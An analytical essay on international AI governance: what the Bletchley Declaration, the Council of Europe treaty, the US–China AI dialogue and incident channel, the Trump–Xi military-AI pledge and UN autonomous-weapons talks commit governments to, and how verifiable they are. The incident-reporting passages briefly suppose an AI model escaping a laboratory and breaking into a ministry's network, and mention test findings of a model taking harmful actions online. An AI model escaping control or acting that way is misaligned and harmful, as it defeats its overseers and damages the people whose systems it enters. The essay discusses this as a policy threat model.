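| Agreement | What governments promised | Is it binding? | Can anyone check? |
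|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | To identify shared risks from frontier AI and cooperate on them | No | It contains little specific enough to check |
| Council of Europe convention, opened in September 2024 | To protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when using AI | Yes, for states that ratify it | Members report to one another, without inspections |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | To hold talks and set up a way to communicate about incidents | No | Only if the governments publicise the talks and the alerts |
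| Trump–Xi meeting in Shenzhen, November 2026 | To keep people involved in military decisions, by the American account | No | Not from outside |
| UN decision on autonomous weapons, November 2026 | To start drafting rules | Governments have not decided | Governments have not decided |

### From Bletchley to the Council of Europe

Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration with the European Union at the first global summit on AI safety. They recognised that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Signing required very little of them, because the declaration did not commit anyone to slow down or admit inspectors. Even this consensus had ended by February 2025, when the United States and Britain refused to sign the closing statement of a follow-up summit in Paris, although China signed it.

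The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, produced the only binding treaty in the table. The United States, Britain and the European Union signed it on the day it opened, but China took no part in negotiating it. The treaty does not cover national defence or most research on systems that are not yet in use, and members need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. A government could therefore ratify the treaty, obey it fully and still train the largest models it could for its armed forces.

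### One dialogue, two official texts

The United States and China agreed to start new talks on AI safety when their leaders met in Beijing in May 2026. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng led a session in New York in September, according to CCTV News' *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the session the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations. US and Chinese officials had already discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden.

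Putting AI into trade talks lets negotiators exchange concessions on different subjects, such as chips for safety rules. But an unrelated quarrel could then end the discussion of AI. In July 2024, for example, China suspended talks on nuclear arms control because of American arms sales to Taiwan.

After Xi's state visit to Washington later in September, each government published its own account of what they had agreed. The table compares the AI passages in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

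| | White House | China |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Purpose of the new channel | Communication about "SI incidents" | Communication about "AI incidents" |

President Trump prefers to call AI in general "super intelligence", so the American wording does not mean that the talks concern only systems far beyond human ability. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (Guangming Online, 2026) reports that China's foreign minister added that the leaders had agreed to prevent the misuse and abuse of AI together,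 but neither AI passage includes that promise.

Neither text defines an incident, which matters more than these differences. Before the summit, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) described a proposal to cover AI incidents that threaten national security. A model that escaped from a laboratory and entered a foreign ministry's network would presumably count. It is less clear whether a government would have to report an escape that its own engineers had contained, or a criminal's use of a model that anyone could download.

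### Did the November session take place?

On 10 November, Bessent said the leaders' coming meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the same day that officials had talked at a technical level but had nothing to announce, IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026) reports.

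On 24 November, five days after the leaders met, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still gave November as the date of the two governments' next AI dialogue. Neither government appears to have announced a session by early December, so there is no good evidence that one took place. Officials could perhaps count their technical conversations, or the leaders' own remarks on AI, as the promised exchange, and the American deadline of "by November" would make that easier. Outsiders cannot tell whether the two governments kept their promise to meet, although this should be one of the easiest kinds of promise to verify.

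### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military uses of AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing the agreement in three ways: humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and nobody should launch a major operation without human involvement. If a commander ordered an attack and drones then chose their own targets, the attack would satisfy the third version but violate the first.

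China's account is vaguer and mentions no agreement about military decisions. Xiong (2026), in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, reports Xi as saying that the two countries should guard against AI's security risks and always keep AI under human control. Trump called for closer cooperation in several areas, including "super intelligence".

Such summaries often leave things out, so the omission does not show Bessent was wrong. But an earlier and narrower promise is better documented. When Biden and Xi met in Lima in November 2024, both governments reported that the leaders had affirmed the need for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

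Neither promise is legally binding, and outsiders could not verify either one. The written record may look the same whether an officer approved a computer's recommendation after two seconds or after an hour of thought.

### Rules for autonomous weapons

Two days after the Shenzhen meeting, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing rules for autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action. They had discussed the subject for 13 years, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Experts now have two years to write a text. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

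Inspectors would have trouble checking such rules. A drone that needs permission to fire may differ only in software from one that does not, and its owner could change the software after the inspectors left.

### Do these agreements fit the argument for failure?

These agreements fit that pattern fairly well. None of them requires a country to give up a lead in frontier AI, and none depends on inspections. Governments also left themselves the most freedom where they had the most to gain by defecting. The Council of Europe's members excluded defence, and two of Bessent's three versions cover only "major" military action. Few leaders would want a machine to start a war for them, so a promise to prevent that is easy to keep. A promise to put a person in charge of every missile interceptor would be harder to keep, because a human decision might come too late.

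But the same pattern would appear if governments did not want limits. In that case, nobody would yet know whether problems with verification or the fear of cheating could cause a serious attempt to agree on limits to fail.

Three facts support this rival explanation. First, neither Washington nor Beijing is known to have proposed a cap on training to the other, so they have had no chance to disagree over inspections as the superpowers did in 1963. Second, the US government has been reluctant even to regulate its own companies, which does not require a rival's cooperation. Third, the two countries have been slow to complete the AI channel, which would require very little of them. The US–Soviet hotline went into service ten weeks after the two governments signed a memorandum specifying its equipment and cable route. Nearly eight weeks after the September summit, Washington and Beijing had still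 not said publicly who would staff the AI channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), though officials may have settled these details in private.

The two explanations are also hard to separate, because the obstacles can weaken political will. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. His reluctance is a lack of will, but it comes from the fear that the United States would lose its lead if it accepted limits. Good inspections might reduce that fear by showing that China was holding back too, but they would not sway a leader who wanted to win even if China stopped.

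A lack of political will therefore better explains why governments have not negotiated a cap, though the obstacles partly explain that lack. The modest agreements might also be a first step toward larger ones. George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group, made a similar point about trade in Ng (2026), *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, saying that the United States and China may start with something relatively easy, such as farm goods, to show results and build trust.

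### Reporting incidents

An incident channel avoids the strongest incentive to defect, since a country can report an accident without slowing its own research. A prompt warning could also stop another country from retaliating over an accident. If an American model escaped and broke into a Chinese ministry's computers, Chinese officials might otherwise think the United States had attacked them.

But they would have to believe the warning, and a government that had ordered the attack would also call it an accident. The US government could support its account with records of what the model had done, but those records might reveal how capable the model was and how it got in. Incident reporting therefore involves the same trade-off between transparency and security as inspections, though in a milder form. Former American officials interviewed for *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security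 interests* (Chow, 2026) saw AI safety talks as a way to learn about China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities, which Chinese officials could see as a reason to say less.

A government may also choose not to report an incident. Suppose reporting it would do the government 10 units of harm, through embarrassment and lost secrets, and being caught hiding it would do 40. Reporting is then the better choice only if the chance of being caught is above 25 per cent. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, Swedish monitors detected the radiation before Moscow announced the accident. A break-in by an AI model gives no such signal, and the first two victims that Anthropic contacted in 2026 had not noticed the break-ins.

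A communication channel works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary. A channel needs staff with orders to pick up during a crisis, when leaders may be least willing to talk.

### Announcing large training runs

Governments could go further and tell each other before a large training run begins. They could still go ahead with the run, so they would give up much less than under a cap. Mistakes in setting the threshold would also matter less, because a notification threshold that is too low only creates more paperwork for governments, while a cap that is too low deprives people of useful technology.

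Such a rule could help with enforcement if states later agreed on a cap. In the earlier example of a 120-day run, the response came too late, on day 135, because the parties had spent 45 days arguing about what the chips were doing. If states had to announce every computation above a certain size, whatever its purpose, failing to announce one would itself be a violation. The parties would not have to settle what the chips were doing first, so the response could come on day 90.

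The main drawback of giving notice of a training run is that a rival learns when a competitor is about to move ahead. The rival might speed up its own work, or sabotage the run if it expected a decisive lead to follow. The United States and Russia have notified each other of long-range missile launches since 1988, and Russia said it would continue even after it suspended New START in 2023. But those notices reveal little, because satellites can detect the launches. Notice of a training run could reveal much more, unless it gave only a rough size and starting date.

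Notices also don't reveal sites that a state chooses to hide. They work best where outsiders already have some chance of finding a large data centre, because a state that expects its site to be found has more reason to announce what it is doing.

### Joint research on verification

Bucknall and colleagues judge possible areas of joint research by whether working together could advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a rival opportunities to do harm. They think research on verification and on shared protocols may be suitable because it can keep these risks fairly low. For example, American and Chinese engineers could test ways of counting chips and recognising training runs at one civilian data centre in each country. They could use an old model whose weights are already public, so neither side would have to reveal its best work.

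This avoids most of the temptation to defect, since a better power sensor gives neither country a lead in AI. It could also reduce later disputes over what counts as adequate evidence, because both sides would have seen how often each method failed.

However, engineers who learn how to catch a cheat also learn how to avoid being caught. That risk is worth taking if they find weaknesses before anyone relies on the system, but it gets worse if they find a flaw and one side keeps it secret. Joint research also doesn't change the underlying incentives, so two governments could learn that a cap can be verified and still not want one.

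### Limiting the spread of the technology

The United States and China could agree to keep the most dangerous models away from other states and criminals while continuing to develop their own. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that such a non-proliferation agreement, combined with rules for how states use the technology, is the only multilateral option with a strong historical precedent. The agreement would not require the two countries to inspect each other's most advanced laboratories or limit their own strength.

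It also does not end their race. In the earlier table based on Armstrong's model, cutting the number of fully hostile teams from five to two lowers the risk of disaster, but not below 50 per cent.

The excluded countries would have reason to object. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons gained access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the nuclear powers promised to pursue disarmament. An AI agreement might similarly have to offer these countries cheap access to safe models, with some protection against suddenly losing it. China would also face a commercial cost, because its developers would have to stop publishing the weights of any model dangerous enough to be covered. And since thieves can copy weights, the agreement would depend heavily on the security of a few companies.

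### One developer for the world

A more radical proposal would give frontier development to a single international project. Supporters sometimes call it a "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory near Geneva, although CERN has no monopoly on particle physics. Inspectors would have less to check than under a cap with many developers, but governments would have to agree to far more than under the other designs here.

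The project's main advantage is that members would share the prize, which Gan's results suggest could do a lot to slow a race. Verification would also be simpler because, as with the nuclear authority proposed in 1946, any large programme outside the project would be a violation whatever its purpose.

Inspectors would still have to find secret programmes, and a member could use what its scientists had learned at the project to build one. The project would also create a new way to gain a decisive lead, because whoever seized its data centres or stole its best model would have the most advanced AI in the world. Governments would have to decide where to put the project and who could give it orders. The United States and China might block urgent safety decisions if each had a veto, but without vetoes, either might leave after losing an important vote.

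A single project would also concentrate the technical risk. As the earlier example of five developers showed, relying on one developer reduces the risk of an accident much less if the danger comes from methods they all use. The risk would fall further if the project used its freedom from competition to develop safer methods, and less if its members pushed it to deliver results quickly.

### Could a cap sharpen the race?

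A cap on training may also leave rivals almost level, because the leader has to stop at the limit while the others catch up. A small violation could then put one of them ahead, and if the agreement collapsed, the race would restart with them closer together than before.

Armstrong's model illustrates how serious this could be. With full hostility and public capabilities, a leader can maintain a level of safety equal to its lead. If the lead is 0.3, the risk of disaster is 70 per cent. If a cap narrows the lead to 0.1 and then fails, the risk becomes 90 per cent. If no disaster happens while the cap holds, the cap reduces total risk as long as its chance of failing is below about 78 per cent (0.7/0.9).

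That leaves a lot of room for a cap to be worthwhile, and the calculation ignores any safety research done in the meantime. But the calculation does count against a short-lived cap that neither side expects to last. A pause that froze both countries' positions would preserve the lead, but the laggard would be less willing to accept it.

### Build institutions now, or wait?

The policy analyst Anton Leicht argues against building international institutions for AI before political incentives shift. He argues that an institution cannot create the support it needs from powerful governments. If it starts too early, it may spend its time on uncontroversial subjects, or commit governments to rules that suit an earlier stage of the technology.

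The AI summits are evidence for his view. The 2023 summit focused on catastrophic risks, but by 2025 the focus had moved towards economic opportunity, and the United States would not sign even a non-binding statement. A treaty body founded in 2023 might also have relied on a fixed compute threshold that would be badly out of date by now. Diplomats also have limited time, so an institution that achieves little can distract them from persuading governments to want a limit.

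The argument for starting early is that preparation takes years, while political opportunities can be short. If verification needs five years of work and governments are willing to act for only two, the work must begin at least three years before they become willing. Preparation may also be cheap compared with what it could achieve. Suppose it costs $100 million a year for five years and has a 5 per cent chance of enabling an agreement that would otherwise fail. The $500 million would be worth spending if the agreement were worth more than $10 billion.

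Britain offers some evidence for preparing early. It set up its AI Safety Institute at the time of the Bletchley summit and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025, when political priorities changed. The institute kept its technical staff, and in 2026 it found in tests that Claude Mythos 5 would take harmful actions on the open internet. It could do this work without an international treaty because one government was willing to fund it.

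Leicht's argument is therefore stronger against new councils and treaty bodies than against technical preparation. Governments must agree on a council's members and powers, and they may agree on the wrong ones if they do not yet take the problem seriously. Engineers can improve a chip register or a power sensor without knowing which treaty will use it. Waiting would be especially harmful for the slowest methods, such as chips that securely count their own operations, which would take more than five years to become widespread according to the estimate Ansari cites.
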